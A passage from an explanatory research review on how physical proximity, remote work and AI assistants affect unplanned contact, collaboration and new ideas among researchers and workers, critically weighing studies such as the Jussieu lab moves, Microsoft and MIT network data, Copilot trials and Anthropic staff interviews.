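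Prohibition changed more than conversation, so the drop could have had other causes. In the Cato Institute brief on the study, Andrews describes two checks. Where voters rejected prohibition in a referendum, patenting in the wet counties did not fall. It also did not fall after states passed laws requiring schools to teach the evils of alcohol, which reflected the same public mood but left the saloons open. These checks make it more likely that closing the saloons caused the drop, but they can't separate the effect of inventors finding partners there from the effect of overhearing things.

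The effect shrank over time, which Andrews attributes to inventors finding new people to talk to. The same recovery may not follow the arrival of AI assistants. The inventors of 1910 lost a place to meet but still had all their reasons for meeting. AI assistants remove some of those reasons, so people may feel less need to replace the conversations they have lost.

For the same reason, none of these results applies directly to AI. The hurricane cancelled every encounter at a conference, useful or not, but using an AI assistant doesn't cancel any. Earnshaw could have used a chatbot all morning and still gone to the talk. The studies give a rough idea of what an encounter is worth, but no study of buildings or conferences can show how many encounters AI displaces.

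### Working closely

Proximity also affects the quality of joint work. Once two Jussieu labs shared a building, their joint papers were 1.36 times more likely to reach the top quarter by citations. There was also weak evidence of more papers in the bottom quarter. Catalini attributes both effects to the ease of working with a neighbour, which makes a mediocre idea seem worth trying and lets people put more effort into a promising one.

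The 248 separated pairs help distinguish the effect of being close on finding a partner from its effect on doing the work. If being close mattered mainly for doing the work, moving apart should have ended many partnerships. On average, separated labs kept publishing together at about the same rate, but fewer of their joint papers reached the top quarter by citations. Clancy, who discusses the Paris moves in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that closeness matters a great deal for starting and consolidating a relationship, and much less once it exists. The drop in highly cited papers suggests that distance still has a downside, even for people who know each other well.

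A conference is probably too short to help in this way. Campos and colleagues checked whether the cancellation harmed papers more if at least two of their authors had been due to attend, and so lost a chance to discuss their work face to face, than if only one had. They found no difference in whether the papers were published or how prominent the journals were, although they could compare journals for only 206 of the papers. Conferences seem to help people by introducing them to suitable co-authors, with whom they then work elsewhere.

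Established researchers and newcomers could lose different things by relying on AI assistants. Someone with twenty years of contacts is like a separated Jussieu lab. They could take most of their everyday questions to an assistant and keep their partners, though they might gradually lose track of what those partners read. A doctoral student who does the same has no partners yet and could miss the chance to find them.

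### When being close doesn't help

Putting people near each other does not guarantee that they will talk. *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) used badges to track contact between staff at the headquarters of two large companies before and after the companies took down the office walls. Face-to-face interaction fell by about 70 percent, and people sent more electronic messages instead. The study covered ordinary corporate offices and measured contact rather than ideas, so the effect on innovation is unclear. But it casts doubt on using distance as a measure of contact, because Allen's curve would have predicted more talk, or at least no less. People in open offices apparently find ways to keep to themselves, and using an AI assistant is another way to do so.

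Contact can also make rivals more guarded. At the Harvard event, people from the same clinical field who talked to each other later wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less than similar pairs who had not talked. Lane and colleagues suggest that these pairs discovered they were competitors. Some decline is plausible, but the estimated drop of about three citations per pair is too large, because the starting point was less than one and citations can't fall below zero. The estimated gain of 1.2 papers for partly overlapping fields comes from the same type of model, which is another reason to treat it cautiously.

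Overall, the reshuffle at Jussieu did not increase collaboration between labs. While a lab was displaced, the share of its on-campus collaboration that involved other labs fell by about two percentage points. Labs did work more with their new neighbours, but their work with labs in other buildings fell by more than twice as much. Catalini's explanation is that the moves forced by the asbestos gave many labs worse neighbours than they would have chosen. Contact with a randomly chosen stranger is, on average, not much use, and the benefit of unplanned contact comes from a few lucky matches.

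Even a lucky match may become less useful over time. The 20 percent increase in shared references means that neighbours were learning from each other, but also that each had less left to tell the other. In the simulations by Zollman and by Lazer and Friedman, well-connected groups stop finding better answers in this way. The separated labs, by contrast, drifted apart in their reading and research topics. Catalini points out that this could lead to more original combinations of ideas later, if the labs get back in touch.

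## What did remote work do to contact between groups and to new ideas?

In spring 2020 the pandemic separated colleagues all over the world, much as the asbestos work had separated some labs at Jussieu. People could still reach each other by email, chat and video. The contact they lost was mostly unplanned, the kind Terence Tao fears AI will reduce. Remote work is therefore the closest large-scale precedent for the effect of AI assistants, though an imperfect one.

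### Microsoft in 2020

The largest study of who stayed in touch with whom comes from Microsoft. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 of the company's American employees from December 2019 to June 2020.

To separate the effect of remote work from that of everything else that happened that spring, such as school closures, Yang and colleagues compared staff who had just left the office with the 18 percent who had already worked from home before the pandemic. The place of work didn't change for those already at home, so the researchers attributed any change in their behaviour to the pandemic and subtracted it from the change among the new remote workers. In a made-up example, if time spent with other departments fell by 5 percent among those already at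 home and by 30 percent among the new remote workers, remote work would account for 25 of the 30 percentage points.

Someone who has always worked from home is also affected when all their colleagues leave the office. To separate the effect of a person's own move from that of their colleagues' moves, the researchers also compared people whose collaborators had mostly been remote already with people whose collaborators had nearly all been in the office. In *The Effects of Remote Work* (Holtz, 2021), a summary for MIT, team member David Holtz shows that the groups had followed parallel trends before the switch, as the method requires. The method also assumes that the pandemic disrupted all the groups equally, which may not be quite right. A parent with an established home office probably coped better than one who had just started working from home.

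Remote work reduced the number of other business groups a person had contact with by 7 percent, and the share of collaboration time spent on those contacts by 26 percent. The number of bridging ties between working groups fell by 9 percent, and their share of collaboration time fell by 41 percent. The share spent on weak ties fell by 32 percent. Most bridging ties therefore remained, but each received about a third less of people's collaboration time on average. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, the two people who connect the groups would still know each other but would talk less often.

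People also added and dropped fewer ties each month, and they relied more on email and messages and less on live conversation. Holtz points out that email and messages may be worse for explaining anything complicated.

The data cover only contact that left a record, so they omit chats by the lift both before and after the switch to remote work. People who could no longer drop in on another department should, if anything, have sent it more messages. Their recorded contact with other groups fell anyway, so the total loss was probably larger than the data show. Yang and colleagues did not measure how this affected the quality or number of ideas at Microsoft.

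### MIT's email

In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (2022), Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues studied the email of 2,834 faculty members and postdocs at MIT. They drew a new network for each day, linking two people if each had emailed the other. They called a tie weak if the two people had no contact in common in that day's network. This definition makes every weak tie a small bridge, even between people who know each other well.

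After MIT halted in-person research on March 23, 2020, the number of weak ties on a typical weekday dropped by 56, or 6.2 percent. The number that had never appeared before dropped by 38, or 38.7 percent. People mostly kept their existing contacts, at least at first, but made far fewer new ones.

To follow the effect over the next sixteen months, Carmody and colleagues estimated what email would have looked like if the campus had stayed open, using weekend email as a guide because few researchers came in on weekends anyway. By this estimate, MIT had lost about 5,100 weak ties by July 2021, or 1.8 per researcher. That total seems to add up the shortfalls of successive weeks, in which case the same missing tie could have been counted many times. The total would then correspond to about 70 missing ties on a typical weekday, close to the initial drop. The long-run fall in new weak ties was too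 uncertain to distinguish from zero. The weekend comparison is also limited because Carmody and colleagues had only three months of data from before the closure, and weekends may have changed somewhat once everybody worked at home.

The evidence on distance is more convincing. New weak ties fell between different labs within 150 metres of each other, but there was no clear change between labs further apart. That pattern fits missed corridor encounters better than childcare or illness, which should have affected people wherever their offices were. Within a single lab, new weak ties rose, presumably because people emailed the small questions they used to ask across the bench.

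Meanwhile, the total number of links between MIT's research units did not change significantly, so an administrator who checked only whether departments were still emailing each other would have seen no problem.

MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, and many labs allowed people in up to three days a week. The number of weak ties rose more sharply than it had at the start of the previous autumn, and nearby labs accounted for a larger share of the new ties than expected. But the total number of new weak ties was no higher than predicted. MIT still limited how many people could eat together, and departments couldn't hold large events, so the reopening only partly tested whether weak ties recover.

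### Two people and a frisbee

Remote work can also change the conversations that do take place. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people and asked them to think of creative uses for frisbees or bubble wrap. Some pairs worked in the same room and others on a video call (Scientific American, *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*). The pairs in the same room came up with 15 to 20 percent more ideas, according to the journalist Edmund Andrews in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2022).

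Brucks and Levav think pairs on video had fewer ideas because they focused on the screen. They had put the same objects in each room, including a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton, and tracked where people looked. Pairs on video looked at each other more and at the room less. People who met in person remembered more of the objects, and those who remembered more tended to have more ideas. Brucks suspects that people keep looking at the screen because looking away seems rude, and suggests turning the camera off.

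The experiment was repeated with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company, who had to propose products that the company might really develop. In-person pairs again had about 15 percent more ideas, and the ideas were more varied. (The researchers left out a group of engineers in Poland who had met in a hotel and, Medical Xpress (2022) reports, showed "a notable preoccupation with the hotel catering's coffee and cookie station".)

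Video did not make people worse at choosing among their ideas. In the laboratory, the video pairs were slightly better at picking their best one. Choosing well is only valuable if there are strong options to choose from, as Brian Uzzi, who reviewed the study for the journal, told Scientific American. But at the company, the engineers on video submitted ideas that were as good as those from pairs who met in person, so a pair that will pursue only one idea may not lose much. The loss could matter more in research, where somebody else may find a use for an idea that the people who had it dropped.

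In these experiments, the researchers assigned each participant one partner. The results therefore concern a different loss from the one at Microsoft and MIT, where people had fewer conversations with outsiders.

### Twenty million papers

The fourth study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counted a team as onsite if all its members were in the same city and remote otherwise. Between 1960 and 2020, the average distance between a paper's co-authors grew from about 100 kilometres to nearly 1,000.

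They judged each paper by its disruption score, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of its sources or along with them. The calculation sorts later papers into three groups:

*D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)*

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If A is 6, B is 2 and C is 12, the score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. If A were 2 and B were 6, the score would be −0.2.

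James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because papers that cite it rarely also cite the work that came before it. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6 percent. Most scores are evidently close to zero, and Lin, Frey and Wu mainly report the share of papers that score above zero. A single citation can decide whether a paper is in that share. A paper with 3 papers in group A, 2 in group B and 200 in group C just counts as disruptive, but it would not if group B had one more paper.

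As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28 to 22 percent, and the share of disruptive patents from 67 to 55 percent. Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research* reported the fall for papers as "roughly a quarter". But remote teams also tend to be larger and more recent, with members further into their careers. When Lin, Frey and Wu adjusted for these differences and compared the same authors in both kinds of team, the share fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents, which are relative drops of about 4 and 3 percent.

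In about 90,000 papers with contribution statements, the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63 percent of the time when they worked onsite and 51 percent when they worked remotely. Their share of the experiments hardly changed. Seniority also mattered more in remote teams. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34 percent, however different their citation counts were. In remote teams, it fell from 33 percent for authors with similar counts to 23 percent for those with the most different counts. A newcomer to a remote team apparently has less say in what the team studies.

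Remote teams were more likely than onsite teams to include a weak tie (94 percent against 82 percent) and to combine disciplines (36 percent against 29 percent). Weak ties were associated with more disruptive work, yet remote teams' work was still slightly less disruptive. This fits Morten Hansen's finding that weak ties help people find knowledge but make complex knowledge harder to transfer. It also suggests that meeting someone from another field is not enough if the two people can't then share complex knowledge.

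### What the disruption score misses

The best-known criticism of the score concerns papers whose references are missing from the database. No later paper can be recorded as citing those references, so B and C are both zero and the paper scores 1, the maximum. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk used the score to argue that science was becoming less disruptive. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) counters that papers with no recorded references drive this trend, which would then mostly reflect better record-keeping. It reports that the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents when those without recorded references are excluded. Park, Leahey and Funk's reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), reports that the decline persists after this exclusion and also appears on four other measures.

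That dispute is about change over time, while Lin, Frey and Wu compare teams. Missing references would distort their result only if they were more common in one kind of team's papers. They might be, because older papers have less complete records and come from less scattered teams, but controlling for when papers were published should remove much of the problem.

The length of reference lists is harder to dismiss. According to the review *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics* (2023), the more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later papers will cite one of them too. A long list can therefore lower a paper's score whatever its content, although the review also cites data in which the relationship reverses for papers with more than ten references. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), large teams seemed less disruptive than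 single authors, but teams of ten or more scored slightly higher after the analysis adjusted for citations and the length of reference lists. Lin, Frey and Wu do not list the length of reference lists among their adjustments, and a gap of 0.9 percentage points is small enough that it might disappear if they included it.

Two of the three researchers have since revised their view of what the score means. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, conclude that it measures whether a paper displaces its most cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. Chance exchange between fields often produces work that doesn't displace its source. If a biologist borrows a method from physics, later papers may well cite both the biologist and the physicist, in which case the work will score as a minor development.

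The evidence on remote teams also conflicts directly. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) studied ten million teams from 1961 to 2020 and found that remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs on average, but that the pattern reversed after 2010. The University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* credits tools such as Google Drive, Zoom and Slack for the reversal. A later study, which Carl Frey also co-wrote, finds that remote teams were at a disadvantage in every period. The two studies overlap so much in researchers, years and type of measure that their disagreement suggests the result depends on fine details of the analysis. The safest conclusion is that distance has at most a small effect on the disruption score of the average paper.

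### When working from home does little harm

Most people who work from home now do so only part of the week. The best experiment on this arrangement found almost no drawbacks. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, studied 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. For six months, people with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day. Hybrid work cut the share who quit by a third, from 7.2 to 4.8 percent. Over the next two years, the two groups had similar promotion rates and performance reviews, including scores for innovation. Programmers in both groups wrote about the same amount of code.

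This is good evidence that working from home two days a week doesn't make people worse at their jobs. It is weaker evidence about chance exchange, because Bloom and colleagues did not measure contact between groups, and everybody was still in the office together three days a week. Trip.com also extended the policy to all staff after the experiment, so the later reviews compare two groups that by then had the same schedule.

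On Wednesdays and Fridays, the staff who had to come in also lost conversations, because many of their colleagues were absent. If those conversations mattered, both groups would have suffered, and comparing them would have hidden part of the loss. The Microsoft study dealt with this by estimating the effect of colleagues' absence separately.

Hybrid work did worse at the Indian company HCL Technologies, where employees can submit ideas through an online portal. In *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024) followed more than 48,000 of them. When everyone worked from home, employees submitted as many ideas as before, but clients were less likely to see the ideas or rate them highly. When the company moved to a hybrid schedule, the number of ideas fell by 22 percent, with a larger drop in teams whose members varied more in how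 often they came in.

These estimates are uncertain because the average employee submitted only one idea every nine years, and the whole company changed schedule at once, which left no comparison group. A model that allows for seasons and a steady trend puts the hybrid drop at about two-thirds instead of 22 percent, so the result depends heavily on what is assumed would have happened anyway. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that hybrid work makes collaboration harder because some people are in a real coffee room while others are in a virtual one. Trip.com may have avoided the worst of this by fixing which days people could stay at home.

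Working from home may even help people come up with ideas on their own. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that control over their schedules and freedom from interruption encourage people to stick with hard problems and try unusual solutions. Similarly, the simulated researchers did better when they heard from each other less often.

Remote tools also make some distant contact easier. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) compares scientific collaboration before, during and after the pandemic, and finds a notable increase in international partnerships after 2020. A researcher could have gained a co-author in another country while losing touch with the lab down the corridor. Whether that leaves the researcher better off depends on how many of the new partners they would have found without in-person contact with nearby colleagues.

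### How far the comparison with AI goes

Remote work made people harder to reach. An AI assistant doesn't make them harder to reach, but it offers an easier way to get an answer, so different conversations are likely to disappear.

Suppose a researcher has some questions that a teammate could answer and others that only a specialist in another department could. The researcher always chooses the quickest way to get an answer. The times below are invented, and they cover everything from finding the right person to understanding the answer.

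| Situation | Asking the teammate | Asking the specialist | Best alternative | Whom the researcher asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes of searching | Both |
| Working remotely | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes of searching | The teammate |
| In the office with an AI assistant | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 minutes with the assistant | Neither |

Remote work leads the researcher to stop asking the specialist but keep asking the teammate, which is roughly what happened at Microsoft, while the assistant replaces both. In practice, though, people may prefer an answer from a person, who might know their project or be easier to trust. If a person's answer is worth five extra minutes, the researcher will go back to asking the teammate but not the specialist, whose answer would have to be worth more than 23 extra minutes. AI assistants could therefore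 repeat the Microsoft pattern, in which outside contact suffers most, if people value human answers only a little more than the assistant's.

The table covers only exchanges that begin with a question, but many of the ties that never formed at MIT would probably have begun with two people standing in the same queue. Using AI should not cause those losses again unless researchers also start coming in less or eating lunch at their desks.

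The video experiments apply even less well to AI assistants. Their explanation depends on people feeling obliged to look at a partner's face, and nobody has to look at a chatbot out of politeness. The finding that remote teams leave newcomers with the technical work doesn't apply directly either, because AI assistants can do some of that work. This might give newcomers more time to help conceive a project, or it might give the team less reason to include them.

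The lessons that carry over to AI are mostly about what to measure. At both Microsoft and MIT, a simple count of the links between groups missed most of the change, so a survey asking researchers whether they still have contacts in other departments could miss a similar decline caused by AI. Tests of AI tools also face the same problem as the Trip.com study. If half the members of a department get an assistant and stop asking the other half for help, the people without one lose those conversations too, so comparing the halves will understate the change.

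Remote work and AI also differ in how easily people can replace the contact they lose. During lockdown, researchers could not meet in the canteen. A researcher who saves three hours a week with an AI assistant can spend that time there, and might have more outside contact than before. But they may have less reason to look for company than the inventors who lost their saloons.

Many researchers now have both a hybrid schedule and an AI assistant. In the example, asking the specialist then takes 40 minutes and asking the assistant takes 2. The gap has grown from 23 minutes to 38, so the two changes together could make people quicker to replace outside contact with AI than either change alone would suggest.

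None of these studies can confirm this, because none measured the use of AI assistants. The Microsoft data end in June 2020 and the MIT data in October 2021. Brucks and Levav published their experiments in April 2022, and the papers and patents that Lin, Frey and Wu studied stop at 2020. All of this was before ChatGPT. The Trip.com reviews continued until June 2023, but they recorded job performance, not whom or what employees had asked for help.

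## Do people ask colleagues less once they have an AI assistant?

Many people who have an AI assistant now ask it before they ask a colleague. The evidence comes mostly from software developers and office workers, and much of it is self-reported. It is less clear whether colleagues talk to each other less overall, because the few studies that recorded behaviour have conflicting results.

The group closest to academic researchers works at an AI company, Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that questions that used to go to colleagues now went first to Claude, the company's AI assistant. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude. Another said they depended on their team 80 percent less, but that the remaining 20 percent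 was crucial.

The first employee was also asking "way more questions" than before, so their questions to colleagues probably fell by less than 80 or 90 percent. Suppose they used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now ask 30 questions in total. Colleagues would still get between 3 and 6 of them. For colleagues to get as many as before, the employee would have to ask between 50 and 100 questions a week, so some drop is likely.

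About half of the staff said collaboration in their team had not changed. Others had noticed a difference, especially in contact between senior and junior staff. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. Some people were glad not to take up a colleague's time. One person disliked how often people answered a question with "have you asked Claude?" If that becomes the normal reply, even people who would rather ask a colleague will have a reason not to.

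The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Anthropic interviewed the first 53 of its employees who responded. They weren't anonymous and they worked for the company that makes Claude, so they might have exaggerated how useful it is, though they had little reason to invent regrets about it. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models are more capable, so an assistant can probably now handle some of the questions that still went to colleagues in 2025.

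Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) found a similar pattern when they interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity*. The interviewees increasingly consulted AI instead of colleagues, and the leader of a testing team said that only one or two people now took part in discussions. An intern saw a benefit, because basic questions no longer took up busier people's time. Some teams had also started consulting an AI assistant together during discussions, which doesn't remove anyone from the conversation.

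### An experiment on asking for help

Interviews also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at work. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Kevin Chow and colleagues tried to do this with an experiment. They gave each of 248 American knowledge workers ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day. In eight scenarios the worker had used AI for part of the job, and in the other two they hadn't. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a named colleague. The researchers averaged the three ratings to measure how much help participants intended to seek.

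Across 2,444 judgements, the score averaged 0.24 points lower when the worker had used AI, as if about one person in four had lowered all their answers by a point. Scores mostly stayed well above the midpoint of the scale, so people still expected to involve their colleagues, but somewhat less. The size of the drop depended on the task.

| Task | What the worker wanted | Change in score with AI |
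|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | New ideas | −0.41 |
| Proofing | Feedback on the work itself | −0.26 |
| Assurance | Confirmation of their own view | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Search | Facts | −0.12 (could be chance) |

This order is close to the worst possible one for the chance exchange of ideas. AI most reduced people's wish for a colleague's help when they wanted ideas, which is when a colleague seems most likely to say something unexpected. It made the least difference for factual questions, which people were already least inclined to take to a colleague. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from their coworkers.

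The result also conflicts with the accounts from Anthropic, where people said they took routine questions to Claude and saved complex or strategic ones for each other. The difference in stakes may explain this. A research team choosing its next project has more reason to want several people's opinions than someone who only needs good enough ideas for a presentation due that afternoon.

Whether the AI had helped with the task or done all of it made no clear difference. Access to the company's own documents and messages also made little difference overall, though one might have expected an assistant with that access to replace colleagues more thoroughly, since much of what colleagues offer is knowledge of the company.

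Scores did depend on whether colleagues could see the conversation with the AI. They were about 0.31 points lower when the worker used AI privately than in a shared workspace. Half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so these figures imply that private use lowered the score by roughly 0.39 points compared with using no AI, and shared use by only about 0.09. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from private use.

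Participants gave several reasons for this. In a shared workspace they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, their colleagues could see that they had already tried to solve it, and they wouldn't have to admit to using AI. A colleague who can see the conversation might also notice something the worker hadn't thought to ask about. But someone called in at the end of a long exchange with an AI has to read it before they can help, and Chow and colleagues warn that this could overload the helpers.

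Much use of AI is private, and some people deliberately hide it. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers and found that some saw removing the signs of AI from their work as a mark of expertise. This gave their colleagues fewer chances to learn from how they had used it. Xia and colleagues also cite a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 53 percent of employees did not tell their employers about their use of AI.

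The experiment measured only intentions, and two of the three ratings were about valuing and using a colleague's feedback, which a person can do without asking for it. The scenarios also began after the worker had finished with the AI, so they left out any question the worker took to the AI instead of a colleague. The experiment may therefore understate the effect.

The participants may have been unusually willing to do without colleagues, because the study only accepted people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. The colleagues in the scenarios were familiar peers who knew much the same things as the worker, so the results provide little evidence about weak ties.

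Another weakness is that everyone saw a scenario without AI first and one with AI second. Going straight from one to the other may have made the purpose of the study obvious. Scores also fell by about 0.01 points with each successive scenario, perhaps because people were getting tired. The AI scenarios came about two places later on average, so tiredness would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.24 points. The analysis adjusts for tiredness, but that adjustment can't correct for people guessing the study's purpose.

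### What people did when they got an AI tool

The best experiment on behaviour found no drop in communication. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. Microsoft's software recorded how everyone spent their time, but not what they wrote or said.

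Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. But they replied to almost exactly as many email conversations as before, about 13.5 a week, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 2.5 percent. Time in meetings did not fall either. People seem to have dealt with the same correspondence faster rather than relied on each other less.

This result is limited evidence. A typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, and the average participant with access used it in only 41 percent of weeks. Both groups could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of having a more convenient assistant, not of having one at all. The number of replies is also a better measure of how often people answered others than of how often they asked. If a worker stops sending questions, some of the drop in replies occurs among colleagues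 outside the experiment.

Totals can also hide a change in who talks to whom, as they did at Microsoft and MIT. A worker could have swapped an exchange with a distant department for one within their own team without changing the number of replies.

Surveys of developers give mixed results. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90 percent of respondents reported no change in how many meetings they had or how many work emails they wrote, and frequent AI users answered much like the others. But a panel of developers in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) reported spending less time communicating, because AI could explain code to them and they had less need to ask whoever wrote it. Developers often ask such questions by chat or in person, so a survey about meetings and email may miss them.

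The strongest sign of displacement comes from open-source software, which developers build in public, often with people they have never met. In June 2022, GitHub, the largest site for this work, began giving free access to its coding assistant, Copilot, to developers on projects above a cutoff in a secret ranking. This is a different product from the Copilot in the office experiment. Developers just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, so a later difference between them could be an effect of the assistant.

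*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this natural experiment to follow developers for two years. Among those with free access, the share of activity spent on coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the share spent on project management, such as discussing bug reports and reviewing other people's code, fell by 10 points. These developers also asked for fewer reviews and moved towards smaller projects, where they worked with 17 fewer people, from a baseline of 22.

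That last figure is too large to take at face value. Only about 16 percent of the eligible developers near the cutoff used the assistant, compared with about 10 percent of those who were not eligible. If every eligible user had stopped working with anybody, the average would have fallen by about 3.5 people (16 percent of 22), not 17. The drop in project management has the same problem. Project management made up about 40 percent of activity to begin with, so if all the eligible users had given it up, the average would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not 10.

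Either the people who used the assistant had far more collaborators and management work than most, or something else also differed at the cutoff. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same shift towards coding with two other statistical methods, so the direction of the shift may well be right, but its size is very uncertain. The study also covers only public projects, and close to half of the assistant's use was in weeks when the developer did no public work.

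It is also unclear how much these developers lost. People who run popular open-source projects often complain of too many requests from strangers, and most would rather be writing code. The developers with free access worked on about 15 more projects that were new to them and tried a wider range of programming languages, so they seem to have come across more unfamiliar code while dealing with fewer people.

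### Whether people use the time for better conversations

An adviser to the developer panel pointed out that someone who no longer has to explain basic commands to colleagues has more time for discussions that need two people. The adviser also suggested that AI could tell people when a coworker's document is relevant to their own plans.

Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, surveyed 152 software professionals and found that those who used AI more for specialist knowledge also consulted their colleagues more. All of them used AI, however, so there was no comparison with non-users. The more curious people might just ask more questions of both AI and colleagues. By contrast, a survey of service workers in China, cited in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, found that those who worked more with AI sought less help.

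There is also some evidence that AI makes people want company. In earlier research described by Chow and colleagues, people who often used AI at work were lonelier, but they also felt a stronger need for contact and helped their colleagues more. This could offset some of the loss, but people can usually help only if they know that somebody has a problem, and they often find out by being asked.

The office experiment gives a rough idea of what people do with the time they save. Those who received Copilot gained about 1.4 hours a week in long stretches without email. Their time in video meetings rose by about 5 minutes, which could be chance, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 10 minutes. So they spent little of the saved time in scheduled conversation. They could have spent it at lunch or chatting in the corridor, which Microsoft's software doesn't record.

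Research on working from home suggests that uninterrupted time also helps people develop new ideas. An expert who answers thirty routine questions a week may have little energy left for anything else, and an AI assistant that answered them instead could help that person more than extra meetings would. Whether the department as a whole benefits depends on whether those questions used to lead to new ideas.

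### Where a routine question leads

If people take routine questions to an AI assistant instead of a colleague, the harm to research depends largely on how often those questions would have led to something unexpected, like the tip about bird migration data in the earlier example. None of these studies counted such cases.

Suppose a researcher asks colleagues five fewer questions a week, or 230 fewer over a working year of 46 weeks. If one question in 1,000 leads to a useful idea that nobody was looking for, the researcher loses about one idea every four years. If one in 50 does, the researcher loses between four and five a year. Both rates seem possible, and a researcher would probably struggle to tell from memory which is more accurate.

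Some indirect evidence suggests that the rate is low. At the Harvard event, people with very similar expertise showed no clear sign of picking up new subjects from each other, and routine questions mostly go to people with similar expertise. The participants who said they wouldn't bother a colleague with a factual question also didn't seem to think they were losing anything by not asking.

The argument for asking colleagues routine questions depends more on the long-term effects. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". Annunziata and colleagues explain that, according to this theory, people keep that knowledge up to date by repeatedly consulting each other. A researcher who asks a neighbour about a software package may learn in passing that the neighbour has just started using satellite images, and so know whom to ask about them a year later.

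On this view, the value of asking a colleague a routine question can appear long afterwards, in a different project, which would make it very hard to detect in a six-month experiment. The hoped-for division of labour, in which people give easy questions to AI and keep hard ones for colleagues, also might not last, because people could gradually lose track of which colleague could answer the hard ones.

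The person who would have answered can lose out too. A senior researcher who hears where a student is stuck may see a connection that the student could not. If the student gets a good answer from an AI assistant instead, the student loses little that day, but the senior researcher never hears about the problem. The engineer at Anthropic whose juniors had stopped asking may have missed such connections, as well as the juniors' companionship.

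Asking for help also gets people acquainted. In the 1980s, Kelley and Caplan studied why some researchers at Bell Labs did much better than others. According to *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, the stars had actively built networks of people with whom they exchanged ideas and help, but were no cleverer than their colleagues. Small requests are a common way to start such a network. It is easier to take a half-formed idea to somebody who has already helped with a broken script than to a stranger.

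Whether people ask colleagues less matters most for newcomers, who also have the most to fear from looking foolish. Hong and Drew (2026) argue in *Who Do You Trust More* that early-career scientists may prefer to test their ideas on an AI, which is patient and supportive, rather than on senior colleagues, whose criticism can feel hostile. The paper is an opinion piece, not a study, but the incentive it describes is real enough.

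The experiment on help-seeking does not establish that AI discourages junior staff from asking for help more than it discourages managers. In the scenarios with AI, junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on the intention to seek help, but the comparison left out the scenarios without AI. Junior staff may have been less inclined to ask for help in the first place, so the gap may not be an effect of AI. The comparison also included only 21 managers.

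## Are researchers sharing fewer questions and unfinished ideas in public?

People also post questions in public, where any stranger can answer and others can find the exchange years later. Suppose 50 people run into the same software error over several years. If the first of them posts it on a public site, the other 49 can read the answer, and perhaps a comment suggesting a better tool for the whole job. If all 50 ask an AI assistant instead, each may get a good answer, but a stranger who knows about the better tool won't see their questions and so can't suggest it.

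AI could lead people to share fewer questions and unfinished ideas in public, because they no longer need to or because they become afraid to. Programmers clearly post fewer questions than they used to. The concern that people are becoming afraid to share is newer. It comes mainly from mathematicians, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

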